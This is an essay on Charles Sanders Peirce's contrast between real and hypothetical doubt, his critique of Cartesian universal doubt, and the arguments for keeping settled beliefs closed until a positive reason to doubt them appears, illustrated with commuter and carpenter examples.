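# Peirce's distinction between real and hypothetical doubt, and when settled beliefs should be reopened

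## What did Peirce mean by belief, doubt and inquiry?

Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914), the American scientist and logician who founded pragmatism, distinguished real doubt from hypothetical doubt. Real doubt arises when something specific, such as a surprise, disturbs a belief. Hypothetical doubt is the thought that a belief might be false, which leaves the belief undisturbed. Peirce held that only real doubt gives anyone reason to investigate. Later pragmatists, above all the American philosopher Isaac Levi, made this a rule about settled beliefs, meaning those that a person does not currently doubt and uses as premises for further reasoning. They held that such a belief should be reopened only when some particular consideration counts against it.

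A woman has caught the last bus home at 11.40 for years. Over dinner, a friend remarks that she could be wrong about the time, since timetables change. She agrees and goes on eating. At half past eleven she reaches the stop and reads a notice that winter hours now apply and the last bus leaves at 11.10. She reads it again, looks up the road and gets out her phone. The friend's remark was true, but it applied equally to almost everything else she believes, whereas the notice counts against one belief in particular. Peirce thought the remark alone should have had none of the notice's effect, and his reasons start from his account of belief and doubt.

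Peirce came to such questions from the laboratory. He held a chemistry degree from Harvard and worked for the US Coast and Geodetic Survey from 1859 to the end of 1891. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Sanders Peirce*, he measured the strength of the earth's gravity there with swinging pendulums, often of his own design. His only academic post was teaching logic at Johns Hopkins University, from 1879 to 1884. Morris Cohen's introduction to *Chance, Love, and Logic* (1923), a posthumous collection of Peirce's work, connects the measuring with the philosophy by noting that anyone who takes fine measurements knows the same observer never gets exactly the same result twice. Someone doing this work cannot stop every time an error is possible, so he needs to know which discrepancies are worth checking.

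Peirce used "logic" to mean much more than the forms of valid argument. Christopher Hookway's *Truth, Rationality, and Pragmatism* (2000) explains that it included the standards and methods that guide people when they try to solve problems and reach settled beliefs. A theory of when to doubt was therefore part of logic, as was the theory of the syllogism.

### Descartes' method, as Peirce read it

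Peirce developed his view in opposition to René Descartes, the French philosopher whom he called the father of modern philosophy. In *A Discourse on Method* (1637), Descartes resolved to discard all his opinions so that he could replace them with better ones, or readmit them once reason had examined them. He would reject as false anything for which he could suppose the least ground for doubt. The senses sometimes deceive us, so he set aside what they had told him. People make mistakes even in simple geometry, so he rejected demonstrations too. And since we can have the same thoughts in dreams as when awake, he supposed that nothing that had ever entered his mind was truer than a dream.

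Descartes could not doubt his own existence, because he had to exist in order to think that everything was false. From this he drew the general rule that whatever we conceive very clearly and distinctly is true, and he argued that the existence of a perfect God guarantees the rule. This allowed him to trust his waking thoughts again.

Four years later, in *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641), Descartes described a quicker way to overthrow his beliefs. Instead of examining them one by one, he attacked only the basic principles on which the rest depended, reasoning that the rest would fall with them. To keep old habits of belief from returning, he imagined a powerful demon bent on deceiving him.

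In his 1868 essay "Some Consequences of Four Incapacities", whose opening pages Cohen reprinted, Peirce summed up Cartesianism in a few maxims. He rejected the two that matter here, that philosophy must begin with universal doubt and that the final test of certainty lies in the individual consciousness. Nobody can begin by doubting everything, he argued; we begin with "all the prejudices which we actually have", many of which it has never occurred to us to question. Someone who follows the Cartesian programme will give up his beliefs only in form, and will not rest until he has formally recovered them. Peirce compared this to travelling to Constantinople by way of the North Pole. He also thought the individual a poor judge of certainty, and pointed to the sciences, where a theory stays on probation until competent people agree about it.

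Scholars have questioned whether Peirce's account of Descartes is accurate. Marcondes (2019), in *Peirce, Descartes and the possibility of a Skeptical Philosophy*, argues that the two men were closer than Peirce's criticism suggests. Descartes did offer reasons for his doubts, and he kept a provisional code of conduct while he pursued them. But the version of Descartes that Peirce attacked is the one that shaped his own theory. Crombie, in *Peirce et Descartes*, reads Peirce's best-known essay on inquiry as aimed directly at the *Discourse*.

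### Belief and doubt

In *The Fixation of Belief*, published in the *Popular Science Monthly* in November 1877, Peirce distinguishes doubt from belief in three ways.

Belief and doubt feel different, and we can generally tell whether we want to ask a question or pronounce a judgment. In Charles Peirce's Projected "Logic of 1873", a set of drafts from 1872 and 1873, he likened this difference to the one between red and blue, and added that the distinction would have almost no significance if there were nothing more to it.

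Beliefs matter because they guide our desires and shape what we do. Peirce's example is the Assassins, the followers of the Old Man of the Mountain, who were said to rush to their deaths at his command because they believed that obedience would bring them everlasting happiness. Had they doubted this, they would not have gone. What counts is the habit that will determine our actions, and the feeling of believing is only "a more or less sure indication" that we have such a habit. The habit puts a person into a condition to behave in a certain way when the occasion arises, rather than making them act at once. The woman at dinner believes for two hours that her bus leaves at 11.40, but does nothing about it until she gets up to go.

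Doubt and belief also differ in how we treat them. We struggle to escape the unease of doubt and reach belief, which is a calm state where we cling, as Peirce put it, to "believing just what we do believe". He compared doubt to the irritation of a nerve, which sets off a reflex, and belief to an acquired association, like the one that makes the mouth water at the smell of a peach.

Peirce wrote in 1877 that doubt never has belief's effect on conduct. In his drafts, which are more careful, he noted that doubt "makes us waver" and comes in degrees that can approach belief as closely as one likes. Someone perfectly confident that an insurance company will honour its contracts will pay a certain sum for a policy, and someone who sees some risk of its failing will pay less. The example makes it a little awkward to draw a sharp line between belief and doubt, because the cautious customer still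 relies on the company enough to buy a policy. The 1877 account does not settle whether this reduced reliance is doubt or a weaker belief.

The irritation and struggle that Peirce describes can be very slight. In "How to Make Our Ideas Clear", the sequel of January 1878, he conceded that his words were too strong for his purpose. By doubt he meant the starting of any question, however small, and by belief its resolution. In his example, he is in a horse-car, finds a five-cent nickel and five coppers in his purse, and must decide which to hand over. "Irritation" is far too strong a word for this, but unless an earlier habit makes the choice for him, he hesitates slightly and makes a small mental effort to decide.

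Peirce's 1878 essay listed three properties of belief: we are aware of it, it appeases the irritation of doubt, and it establishes in us a rule of action, or habit. *What Pragmatism Is* (Peirce, 1905) dropped the requirement of awareness and made habit central. It describes belief as "a habit of mind essentially enduring for some time", and mostly unconscious. Like other habits, a belief is "perfectly self-satisfied" until it "meets with some surprise that begins its dissolution". This fits the woman at dinner better than the 1878 list does, since she was not thinking about buses. In a footnote, Peirce widens the term further to mean the contrary of doubt, whatever the degree of certainty or the subject.

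In the same paragraph (CP 5.417, meaning volume 5, paragraph 417 of his *Collected Papers*), Peirce describes doubt as the privation of a habit, not a second habit competing with the first. He adds that this privation, to be anything at all, must be "a condition of erratic activity" that a new habit somehow has to replace. This describes the woman at the bus stop almost literally. She had a way of getting home and now has none, so she reads, looks, walks a few steps and comes back. Doubt also differs from ignorance, since a visitor who has never heard of the 11.40 does not doubt it. In the drafts, Peirce had placed complete ignorance, never having conceived the proposition at all, further from belief than doubt is.

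So doubt, on this account, is an interruption in a way of acting, not a low estimate of how likely something is or a sentence one could write down. A person who says "I might be wrong" but acts exactly as she would have anyway has not, by this standard, begun to doubt.

### Inquiry and the four ways of ending it

Peirce called the struggle from doubt to belief "inquiry", though he admitted that the word is sometimes not very apt, since it covers a moment's hesitation over a nickel as well as a career in astronomy. The struggle begins with doubt and ends when the doubt ends, so he concluded that "the sole object of inquiry is the settlement of opinion". He wrote that a firm belief satisfies us as soon as we reach it, whether it is true or false, even though we may fancy that we want a true one. At most, he argued, we seek a belief that we shall think true, but saying so adds nothing, because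 we think each of our beliefs is true.

The argument is too quick, because inquiry can stop at conviction without aiming only at conviction. A man hunting for his keys stops when he thinks he has found them, but he wants the keys, not just the belief that he has them. Peirce later described the goal in more demanding terms, advising his reader in 1905 to speak of wanting "a state of belief unassailable by doubt" instead of the "Truth". An opinion that merely happens to be settled for now does not meet that description.

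One consequence Peirce drew in 1877 is separate from the dispute about aims. He held that a demonstration needs to start only from propositions that nobody concerned actually doubts, even if they could be doubted, because such premises already do everything a premise can do. Descartes, by contrast, looked for propositions that could not be doubted.

If inquiry aims to settle opinion, any method that settles it seems to qualify, and Peirce compared four. Tenacity means holding on to what one already believes and avoiding anything that might disturb it. Peirce thought people could not keep this up among neighbours who disagree with them. Under the method of authority, a state or church teaches approved doctrines, keeps contrary ones from people and punishes dissent. Under the a priori method, people discuss ideas freely and adopt whatever seems "agreeable to reason", as Plato did when he found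 it fitting that the distances between the celestial spheres should be proportional to the lengths of strings that sound in harmony. Peirce chose the method of science, which bases belief on real things whose characters do not depend on our opinions about them, so that anyone with enough experience who reasons enough about it will reach the same conclusion.

Peirce wrote in 1878 that Descartes rejected authority as the source of truth and looked for a more natural source in the human mind, and so moved directly from the method of authority to the a priori method. On this reading, discarding his old opinions changed less than it seemed to, because Descartes still readmitted beliefs according to how they struck him when he looked inward. People who felt quite clear about fundamental principles went on holding opposite ones.

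### The texts and their dates

Peirce returned to these ideas for more than forty years, and his wording shifted. *Of the Difference between Doubt & Belief*, a manuscript from mid-May 1872, already contains the three differences almost word for word as he printed them five years later. He remembered reading an early version of the whole argument that year to the Metaphysical Club, a group of young men who met fortnightly in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Much of the later debate draws on his 1898 Cambridge lectures, which covered theory and practice among other topics, and on "Issues of Pragmaticism", which followed *What Pragmatism Is* in the same volume of *The Monist*, a philosophical journal.

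| Date | Text | Place in the *Collected Papers* | Main matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1868 | "Some Consequences of Four Incapacities" | CP 5.264–317 | Attack on Descartes' universal doubt |
| 1872–73 | Drafts for a book on logic | CP 7.313–361 | Degrees of doubt; early form of the four methods |
| November 1877 | "The Fixation of Belief" | CP 5.358–387 | Belief, doubt, inquiry, four methods |
| January 1878 | "How to Make Our Ideas Clear" | CP 5.388–410 | Belief as a rule of action |
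| 1898 | First Cambridge lecture | CP 1.616–648 | Belief in science and in practical life |
| April 1905 | "What Pragmatism Is" | CP 5.411–437 | Belief as habit, doubt as its privation |
| 1905 | "Issues of Pragmaticism" | CP 5.438–463 | Common sense and its criticism |

The dates of Peirce's writings need checking because the *Collected Papers*, which began to appear in the 1930s, are not in chronological order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that the editors often assembled a single entry from writings of very different periods, some of which directly contradict one another. Two neighbouring paragraphs on doubt may therefore have been written thirty years apart.

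## What makes a doubt real rather than hypothetical?

Peirce developed the contrast between real and hypothetical doubt piecemeal from 1868 to 1905, usually while criticising Descartes. His emphasis moved from the reason for a doubt to its effects, and then to its origin.

### The passages from 1868 to 1905

In *Some Consequences of Four Incapacities*, Peirce argued that nobody can start philosophy by doubting everything. He conceded that a student may later find reason to doubt something he used to believe, but in that case "he doubts because he has a positive reason for it", not because of Descartes' maxim. Peirce asked philosophers not to "pretend to doubt in philosophy what we do not doubt in our hearts".

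Peirce did not explain what makes a reason positive, but an example he used later in the essay to illustrate probable inference gives some idea. A man with cholera is livid, cold and without a perceptible pulse. A physician bleeds him copiously, and the next morning he is well enough to be about. Someone who knows nothing more may fairly infer that bleeding tends to cure cholera. But suppose he learns that recoveries from cholera are often sudden, and that the physician knew of a hundred other trials and kept quiet about the results. Peirce wrote that the inference would then lose all its validity. Together, these facts remove the support for the belief without proving that bleeding is useless. The mere thought that there might have been other patients is different, because anyone could have it about any cure, whether or not such patients existed.

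In *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), Peirce emphasized what doubt does. He wrote that some philosophers had imagined that asking a question or writing it down was enough to start an inquiry. He replied that turning a statement into a question does not stir the mind to struggle after belief. That takes "a real and living doubt", and without one "discussion is idle". For example, anyone can turn "the Danube flows east" into "does the Danube flow east?", but the rewording doesn't lead anyone to check an atlas. Peirce had made the same point in drafts from a few years earlier, where he wrote that "Living doubt is the life of investigation."

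The 1877 essay also distinguishes doubting a belief from saying that one doubts it. In a sentence that Christopher Hookway quotes in *Belief, Confidence, and the Method of Science*, the opening chapter of his *Truth, Rationality, and Pragmatism*, Peirce considers people who discover that something extraneous to the facts determined one of their beliefs. He supposes that his reader is one of those who will then "not merely admit in words that that belief is doubtful" but will really doubt it, so that it stops being a belief. Someone who only admits the doubt in words still holds the belief.

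In *What Pragmatism Is* (1905), Peirce mocked the idea that people can doubt at will. He complained that philosophers who propose to begin by doubting everything talk as if doubting were "as easy as lying", a phrase Hamlet uses about playing a pipe when speaking to a courtier who cannot play one. If doubting means "to write down on a piece of paper that you doubt", Peirce continued, then doubt has nothing to do with any serious business (CP 5.416).

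In the companion article, "Issues of Pragmaticism", Peirce wrote that "genuine doubt always has an external origin, usually from surprise" (CP 5.443, quoted in Boyd, *Levi's Challenge and Peirce's Theory/Practice Distinction*). He added that a man can no more create a genuine doubt by an act of will than he can give himself a genuine surprise. He contrasted this with imagining the condition of a mathematical theorem, which takes only willingness. A student who hears "let ABC be a triangle with two equal sides" simply supposes it.

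Boyd also quotes Peirce's passage on "paper doubts", which describes the critical common-sensist, a philosopher who accepts that there are beliefs nobody can now doubt but expects that people may come to doubt some of them later. He thinks highly of doubt, but paper doubts do not satisfy him, and he insists on "the heavy and noble metal, or else belief" (CP 5.514). The image suggests paper money, which is easy to print, and Peirce thought that most philosophical doubt was just as easy to produce.

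### The marks of real doubt

According to these passages, real doubt has a specific cause or reason, does not arise at will, unsettles conduct, and drives inquiry.

A real doubt starts from something in particular. In 1905 Peirce imagined an objector, Mr. Make Believe, who says that there are scores of things he does not doubt, but that he cannot persuade himself he is right about all of them. Peirce answered that this, even if established, would show only that "doubt has a limen", or threshold, meaning that a doubt arises only in response to a stimulus of a certain strength. Hypothetical doubt has no such stimulus, because the thought "I could be mistaken" does not challenge any particular belief.

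No one can start a real doubt by deciding to, or end it on a chosen date. In *Polanyi and Peirce on the Critical Method*, Agler quotes a 1906 book review in which Peirce noticed that Descartes apparently felt sure his universal doubt would end in a month or two. Descartes could be sure because his doubt was hypothetical and he controlled it throughout.

Hildebrand, in *Genuine Doubt and the Community in Peirce's Theory of Inquiry*, finds Peirce ambiguous about whether genuine doubt always comes from outside. In some places Peirce made outside origin the distinctive mark of genuine doubt. In others he stressed novelty, as when he wrote that a belief can break only through "some novel experience, whether external or internal". Suppose a club treasurer adds up a column of figures and gets 412, then adds it again and gets 421. In one sense the experience is entirely internal, but she did not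 choose the second total, and it surprises her as much as an external event would. If "external" means outside the control of the will, both of Peirce's statements fit her case. His comparison of doubt with surprise supports this reading, since he says a man cannot surprise himself by a simple act of will.

Real doubt also shows in what people do. In the same 1906 review, Agler reports, Peirce considered Descartes' resolution to go on behaving as if he still held his old beliefs. Peirce found it incredible that a man could keep this up for days without believing there was any advantage in it. On Descartes' plan, a man who had given up the belief that fire burns would still reach for the tongs every time he stirred the coals. Agler concludes that, for Peirce, neither what people say nor what they feel can settle whether they doubt, so someone can sincerely claim to doubt something and be wrong.

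A man's use of tongs is weaker evidence that he believes fire burns than Peirce thought. Someone who had really stopped believing it, without coming to believe the opposite, would still have reason to use tongs, because using them is no trouble and a burn hurts. A doubter might instead show some hesitation, or hold a finger cautiously near the coals to find out. A man who stirs his fire exactly as before for two months, and never looks into the matter, does not doubt that it burns.

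The last mark of real doubt is that it makes people look for an answer. In 1877 Peirce called the irritation of doubt "the only immediate motive" for the struggle to attain belief. This may be partly because a surprise gives the inquirer somewhere to start. The treasurer whose totals differ by nine knows which column to recheck, and may suspect that she has swapped two digits. Someone who merely grants that her accounts could contain an error has no more reason to check one page than another. Peirce did allow that feigned hesitation plays a great part in scientific inquiry, so a question asked without real doubt can still be useful.

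### An empty platform

A man catches the 8.15 to the city every weekday. Over breakfast one Monday, it occurs to him that timetables can be wrong. He is right and could give examples, but he has no more reason to doubt the time of this train than the opening hours of his bank. Nothing happened to prompt the thought, and he soon drops it. He leaves the house at the usual time without looking anything up.

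At ten past eight he walks onto the platform, where there are normally thirty or forty people, and finds it empty. He did not arrange this and cannot stop it from bothering him. He slows down, checks his watch, and goes back to look at the departure board. Within a few seconds all four marks of real doubt have appeared, though he has learned hardly anything about the reliability of timetables in general.

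He cannot tell from the empty platform which of his beliefs is wrong. He may have the wrong time or the wrong platform, his watch may be slow, or today may be a public holiday. He doubts only this small group of beliefs and takes everything else for granted, including that this is his station and that the board is more or less up to date. He could not inquire without those beliefs, since they make it sensible to read the board.

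A stranger who has come an hour early to meet a friend might see the same empty platform and feel no surprise. On Boyd's account of Peirce, people's beliefs create expectations, and evidence that upsets those expectations surprises them into doubt. Whether an empty platform is a stimulus to doubt therefore depends on what the person already believes.

Suppose the board shows that the 8.15 is running on time from platform 3, where the usual crowd is already waiting. The man's belief about the time was true all along, but his doubt was still real, and he was right to act on it. A positive reason has to count against a belief, but it need not be conclusive and can turn out to be misleading.

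### Cause, conduct and reason

"Real doubt" can mean three things. The man on the platform has all of them, which makes the example clear but the ambiguity easy to miss.

On a causal reading, a doubt is real if something specific caused it, other than the person's decision to doubt. On a behavioural reading, it is real if it interrupts a habit, so that the person acts, or is ready to act, differently. On a normative reading, it is real if the person has a good reason for it. The man's thought at breakfast met none of these conditions. His doubt at the platform met all three, because finding the platform empty caused the doubt, gave him a good reason for it, and changed what he did.

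Peirce used all three readings. His remarks about outside origin and the limen are causal, since they concern what produces a doubt. The tongs and the description of doubt as "the privation of a habit" are behavioural. The "positive reason" of 1868 is at least partly normative, although the "because" in "He doubts because he has a positive reason" can mean either that the reason led to the doubt or that it justifies the doubt. Ordinarily the reason does both.

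Another sentence in the 1868 essay is plainly normative. Peirce wrote that a theory's author "ought" to start having doubts about it when critics who are disciplined, candid and careful reject it. He would not have needed "ought" if the doubts always came, so he was allowing for an author who has a positive reason to doubt his theory but remains undisturbed. On the causal and behavioural readings, that author has no real doubt.

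A doubt can also be real without a good reason behind it, as Peirce's change of mind about sentiment illustrates. In 1877 he expected right-minded readers to doubt any belief that they found to rest on something other than the facts, which, Hookway points out, includes beliefs that rest on sentiment. Twenty years later he advised people to rely on instinct and sentiment in practical matters. Suppose a reader in 1877 discovered that one of his moral convictions came from sentiment and promptly became unable to rely on it. His doubt would be real, since it had a specific cause and changed his conduct, but by Peirce's later standards he would not have had a good reason for it.

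People can also act in ways that leave room for error when nothing has caused them to doubt. A commuter who always allows ten extra minutes because trains are sometimes early has done this, but nothing has disturbed his belief that the train leaves at 8.15, and leaving early is just one of his habits. On the behavioural reading, then, real doubt has to show up as a change in what someone does, since long-standing precautions are compatible with complete confidence.

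Peirce's own account raises a difficulty for the normative reading. If nobody can doubt at will, it seems pointless to tell a theorist that he ought to doubt his theory. Peirce even wrote in 1905 that "what you cannot in the least help believing" is not, strictly speaking, wrong belief. But he linked blame to a person's power of *previous* self-control (CP 5.419). He thought that a person prepares for the next occasion by reflecting on how he acted last time, and that thinking is a kind of conduct largely open to this control. Peirce did not apply the point to doubt in those paragraphs, but it fits. The theorist cannot make himself doubt when he reads a hostile review, but over the years he can become someone whom a careful review disturbs, and he may deserve blame if he has made himself unresponsive to such reviews.

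### How commentators choose between the readings

The choice of reading affects whether Peirce seriously disagreed with Descartes. Agler reports that three critics, Robert Meyers, Arnold Johanson and Susan Haack, think Peirce's criticism does not apply to Descartes because it concerns what people actually manage to doubt. Meyers argues that Descartes needed only beliefs that it is possible to doubt. Johanson argues that Descartes could separate philosophical doubts from heartfelt ones and keep the former out of daily life. Haack describes Descartes's method as a policy for avoiding false beliefs, and says it does not require anyone to doubt deliberately.

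Agler also reports that Lesley Friedman defends Peirce with a list of marks close to the four above. She describes real doubt as an emotional experience that stimulates inquiry, is involuntary, comes from some internal or external experience, and makes the person hesitate. Friedman overemphasizes emotion, since Peirce counted even slight hesitation over which coins to pay with as doubt. Agler's more serious objection is that if Peirce simply had a richer notion of doubt than Descartes did, Descartes could reply that he was using the word in another sense, and their dispute would be only about what the word means.

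Agler argues that Peirce had a reason to adopt the stricter notion. Descartes applied his method to the senses and to geometry, but he never asked what it takes to doubt something, as opposed to claiming or seeming to doubt it. A rigorous doubter would have to ask this, and would find that words and inner impressions are poor evidence of doubt. This explains why Peirce paid so much attention to conduct, but not why a person *should* have a reason before reopening a belief, because someone can hesitate, lose sleep and start investigating for no good reason.

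Hildebrand emphasises the causal reading most. He holds that genuine doubt helps scientific opinion to converge because it comes from experience, which inquirers do not control. He is therefore uneasy about Peirce's 1877 statement that reflecting on how we formed a belief can make us reject it by "creating a doubt in the place of that belief". Hildebrand thinks "creating" was loosely chosen, and that reflection only helps people recognise doubts they already have. If inquirers could create genuine doubts at will, he argues, they might do so to protect a favoured theory, and opinions would diverge.

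The worry is reasonable, but it does not require this rereading of Peirce. The reader who discovers that one of his beliefs has an extraneous origin did not doubt it beforehand, so reflection has given him a new doubt, though he did not produce it at will. He can decide to examine how he came by a belief, just as the treasurer can decide to add the column again, but neither can decide what he will find.

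Boyd's version is closer to logic than to psychology. He writes that the beliefs a person does not doubt determine which possibilities of error are genuine and which are merely paper. On this account, whether a possibility is hypothetical depends on how it relates to the person's other beliefs, not on feeling or hesitation. *The Development of Fallibilism in the Philosophy of Charles Peirce* (2026) connects Peirce's criticism of methodical doubt with his fallibilism, which it traces to his recognition that inquirers' faculties and methods are limited. That approach fits the normative reading best, because a theory of how to cope with limited faculties is a theory of what inquirers should do.

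Hookway mostly combines the readings. He describes the 1877 model as one in which surprise, usually perceptual, turns stable belief into living doubt, which is a causal claim. He adds that whatever we currently believe "has a presumption in its favour", which is a normative claim. He finds the same mixture in Peirce's case against the rival methods of settling belief. On one interpretation, Peirce is asking which methods people can keep up, given their psychology. On another, he is asking which methods fit the assumptions that everyone makes when reasoning. Hookway thinks that each interpretation is partly correct, and that in 1877 Peirce could not yet join them into one argument.

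His discussion concerns methods, but it also helps explain doubt that arises from disagreement. A man may find that his neighbours, who seem as sensible as he is, think he is wrong. Peirce wrote that anyone dissatisfied by two conflicting propositions has already conceded, if only vaguely, that there is something for a proposition to match. On the psychological interpretation, by contrast, people simply happen to find disagreement unsettling. If the man assumes that there is a fact of the matter, his neighbours' opinions bear on whether he has got it right, so the assumption that makes the disagreement disturbing also makes it a reason for doubt.

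The two readings do not always coincide, and a rule about when to reopen settled beliefs has to rely on the normative one. If the rule required only a disturbance with a specific cause, a bad dream about missing the train would satisfy it, and an author who read a dozen careful refutations and felt nothing would not be breaking it. The rule requires what Peirce called a "positive reason" in 1868. Surprise, which he stressed in 1905, is the usual source of such a reason.

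## Why should a settled belief stay closed until there is a reason to doubt it?

Peirce gave several arguments for keeping a settled belief until there is a positive reason to doubt it, often without distinguishing them, and twentieth-century philosophers added more. These arguments do not all support the same conclusion, because the advice to leave a settled belief closed can mean three different things.

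A carpenter has used the same tape measure for nine years, and every cut she makes depends on her belief that it is accurate. She *may* keep that belief as long as nothing counts against it (the permission claim). She *need not* justify it to herself before relying on it, so she is not at fault if she cannot say why she trusts the tape (the exemption claim). And she *ought not* to reopen it, so she would be making a mistake if she stopped trusting the tape one morning while all her joints still fit (the prohibition claim).

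Someone can accept one of these claims and reject another. A strict foreman might give the carpenter permission without exemption, letting her use the tape today if she tests it by Friday. An easygoing foreman might give her both but reject prohibition, and so not object if she replaced the tape for no reason. Prohibition is the strongest claim, but it still allows her to check the tape against a steel rule out of curiosity, as long as she continues to believe the tape is accurate and would rely on it for cuts in the meantime.

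The table sets out six arguments, with the most that each one supports.

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Impossibility | Nobody can doubt at will. Nobody has a duty to do the impossible. | Permission |
| Starting point | Inquirers can set out only from their present state of mind. That state includes many beliefs they do not doubt. | Permission to begin with those beliefs |
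| Idleness | Feigned doubt ends by recovering the beliefs it began with. A procedure that ends where it began achieves nothing. | Exemption from feigned doubt |
| Sufficiency | A premise does its job if nobody doubts it. Further justification cannot improve it. | Exemption, once the argument is repaired |
| Symmetry | Doubt needs a reason as much as belief does. The bare possibility of error is not a reason. | Prohibition, but only with a further assumption |
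| Presupposition | Every doubt relies on something that the doubter does not doubt. | Permission for some beliefs at any one time |

### What nobody can do

Peirce wrote in 1868 that "We cannot begin with complete doubt", and later denied that anyone can doubt at will. If he is right, and nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do, then we are permitted not to doubt a belief when we could only do so at will. For example, a carpenter who cannot doubt her tape measure just by deciding to does nothing wrong by not doubting it.

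Being unable to doubt a belief does not exempt people from justifying it, because they can still look for reasons to believe it. A student who cannot doubt that 7 is prime can still prove it, and a teacher can reasonably ask her to.

If nobody can doubt at will, that does not justify a rule against doing so, because the rule would forbid nothing. A useful rule must concern things people can do, such as setting a belief aside, declining to use it as a premise, or spending months examining its grounds. Since people can do these things, any objection to them must rest on something other than impossibility.

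According to Agler, Pierre Gassendi, Thomas Hobbes and Marin Mersenne raised a version of this objection in Descartes' lifetime, complaining that he did not truly doubt what he claimed to doubt. But Descartes' method required him only to find some reason for doubt, and in a letter of 1643 he held that the intellect can doubt more than the will can. Peirce's remark about impossibility does not count against that position.

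Even the permission to leave a settled belief closed has limits. In 1905 Peirce distinguished between things we cannot do only because nothing has moved us to make the great effort required, and things that nobody can do because of their nature (CP 5.419). When we say "I cannot think otherwise", he wrote, we are supposing from experience that the impossibility is of the second kind, and he allowed that we might thoroughly disbelieve tomorrow what we cannot help believing today. The carpenter's inability to doubt her tape is probably of the first kind, since a month spent reading about manufacturing defects might well shake her trust in it.

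Being unable to doubt something is also poor evidence that it is true. *Critical Reflection and Common-Sense Beliefs* (Poggiani) quotes Peirce's warning that the simplest suggestion may let us imagine what no effort could make us imagine before (CP 2.30). Peirce's example is the principle that a whole is greater than any of its parts. The even numbers are only a part of the whole numbers, but there are as many of them as there are whole numbers, because every whole number has its own double and all the doubles are even. Someone who had never been able to doubt the principle was not to blame, but was wrong to think it held for every collection.

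Peirce also argued that people cannot begin an inquiry without the beliefs they already have. In 1905 he complained that philosophers of very different kinds tell us to begin from a state of mind that nobody is in. He meant Descartes, but also those who would begin from the first impressions of sense, forgetting that what we perceive is already the product of mental work. Peirce wrote that we can set out only from the state in which we find ourselves, which includes "an immense mass of cognition already formed". He added that anyone who managed to shed all of it might have made knowledge impossible for himself.

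Descartes' own practice supports this. Agler points out that Descartes, having resolved to question everything, still readily described himself as a thing that doubts, understands, affirms, denies, wills and imagines. Agler concludes that a strict doubter must also question what doubting and thinking are, and will end in total scepticism, while a lenient doubter lets in unexamined beliefs. Either way, Descartes' method provides no starting point for a philosophy with positive results.

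The argument that we have to begin with the beliefs we already have covers only the first step. Someone could begin with all her beliefs in place and then immediately start setting them aside one at a time. The argument also applies equally to every belief. A man convinced that the moon is hollow has to begin with that belief too, but this gives him no reason to keep it. For that he would need the further principle that already having a belief counts in favour of keeping it, which the American philosopher Gilbert Harman later defended.

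### What more doubt would add

Peirce compares feigned doubt to travelling to Constantinople by way of the North Pole. The traveller does reach the city, but could have reached it much sooner by going straight there. If people who feign doubt are bound to recover every belief they gave up, they know from the start what they will end up believing, and the doubt achieves nothing.

Agler likens Descartes' project, on this view, to whitewashing, and reports the evidence Peirce gave in his 1906 book review. Descartes had spent eight years at an excellent Jesuit college. Peirce thought Descartes must have known that his most famous argument, "I think, therefore I am", came from Augustine, and thought he had modelled the form of his books on Augustine's *Confessions*. Descartes also used results from Galileo and Thomas Harriot without mentioning them. After supposedly clearing his mind, he arrived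 at much of what he had been taught.

This shows that Descartes did not escape his education, but it does not show that feigned doubt always restores every belief it suspended. A proofreader may read a page she believes is clean as if it were full of mistakes. Usually she finds none, but occasionally she finds a wrong date, which gives her a real reason to doubt the page. The pretence is useful because she cannot tell beforehand which pages contain errors.

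Re-examining a belief can also be useful when the belief does not change. Agler notes that Descartes said his arguments for the existence of the material world were valuable because they turn out to be less solid than the arguments for our own minds and for God. He did not value them as proof, since nobody seriously doubts that the material world exists. Whether or not he was right, someone who recovers a belief and learns how well it is supported has gained something. Peirce made a concession that covers this case in *The Fixation of Belief*, where he wrote that once doubt has ceased, further thought about the subject would have no purpose "except that of self-criticism", a phrase Descartes could have used to describe his whole project.

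The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued more broadly that methodical doubt is useless. His examples, which Agler lists, include Newton's *Principia*, Max von Laue's discovery that crystals diffract X-rays, and J. J. Thomson's discovery of the electron. Polanyi thought each scientist extended existing beliefs and felt that they fell short somewhere, but did not doubt them methodically. These examples are good evidence that doubt is not the main route to discovery, but weaker evidence that it fails to catch mistakes, which is what most people want from it. A list of successes leaves out the errors that nobody looked for.

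So the carpenter does not have to pretend that her tape is unreliable and then argue her way back to trusting it. If she does, the strongest objection is that she has wasted an afternoon, which rules out the exercise only for people who are short of time.

The sufficiency argument supports a more general exemption from justification. Peirce let a demonstration start from premises that nobody actually doubts, because "they cannot be more satisfactory than they are". Justifying them further would not resolve any doubt.

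The word "satisfactory" is the problem, because a premise can satisfy everyone and still be false. In the same essay, Peirce recalls a friend who begged him not to read a certain newspaper in case it changed his opinion about free trade. The friend reasoned that Peirce was no specialist in political economy, so fallacious arguments might deceive him, and that since he already accepted that free trade was right, he would not want to end up believing something untrue. Had Peirce taken the advice, his belief might have remained free from doubt, but he could still have put it on a better footing by reading the paper and seeing whether the belief survived.

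Peirce thought that nobody could keep holding beliefs this way among people who disagree. But that is a prediction about how long such a belief will go undoubted, and it does not show that the belief cannot be improved today.

The argument works better as a claim about where justification can stop. Any justification uses premises, and if people had to justify each premise before using it, they could never begin. Poggiani finds the same thought in Peirce's account of self-control. We can criticise our beliefs, and then our criticisms, with no obvious limit. But Peirce held that nobody can have completed an endless series of such efforts, so we must have some beliefs we have never criticised. Undoubted beliefs are a sensible place to stop, because nobody has a question about them.

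Leaving a settled belief closed is less reckless than it may sound. In 1868 Peirce advised philosophers to rely on many varied arguments rather than on the conclusiveness of any one. He said reasoning should be like a cable, whose fibres can be very slender if they are numerous and closely connected, rather than a chain, which is no stronger than its weakest link. Someone who reasons this way does not need any single premise to be immune to error.

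This version of the argument exempts settled beliefs from justification until there is a reason to doubt them, and Levi later built this exemption into his formal theory. The exemption covers only the justification people owe themselves. If a customer complains that a shelf is five millimetres too short, someone now doubts the carpenter's measurement, and the carpenter owes the customer an answer. The argument also gives the carpenter no reason to avoid seeking more justification than she needs.

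### Whether doubt needs reasons too

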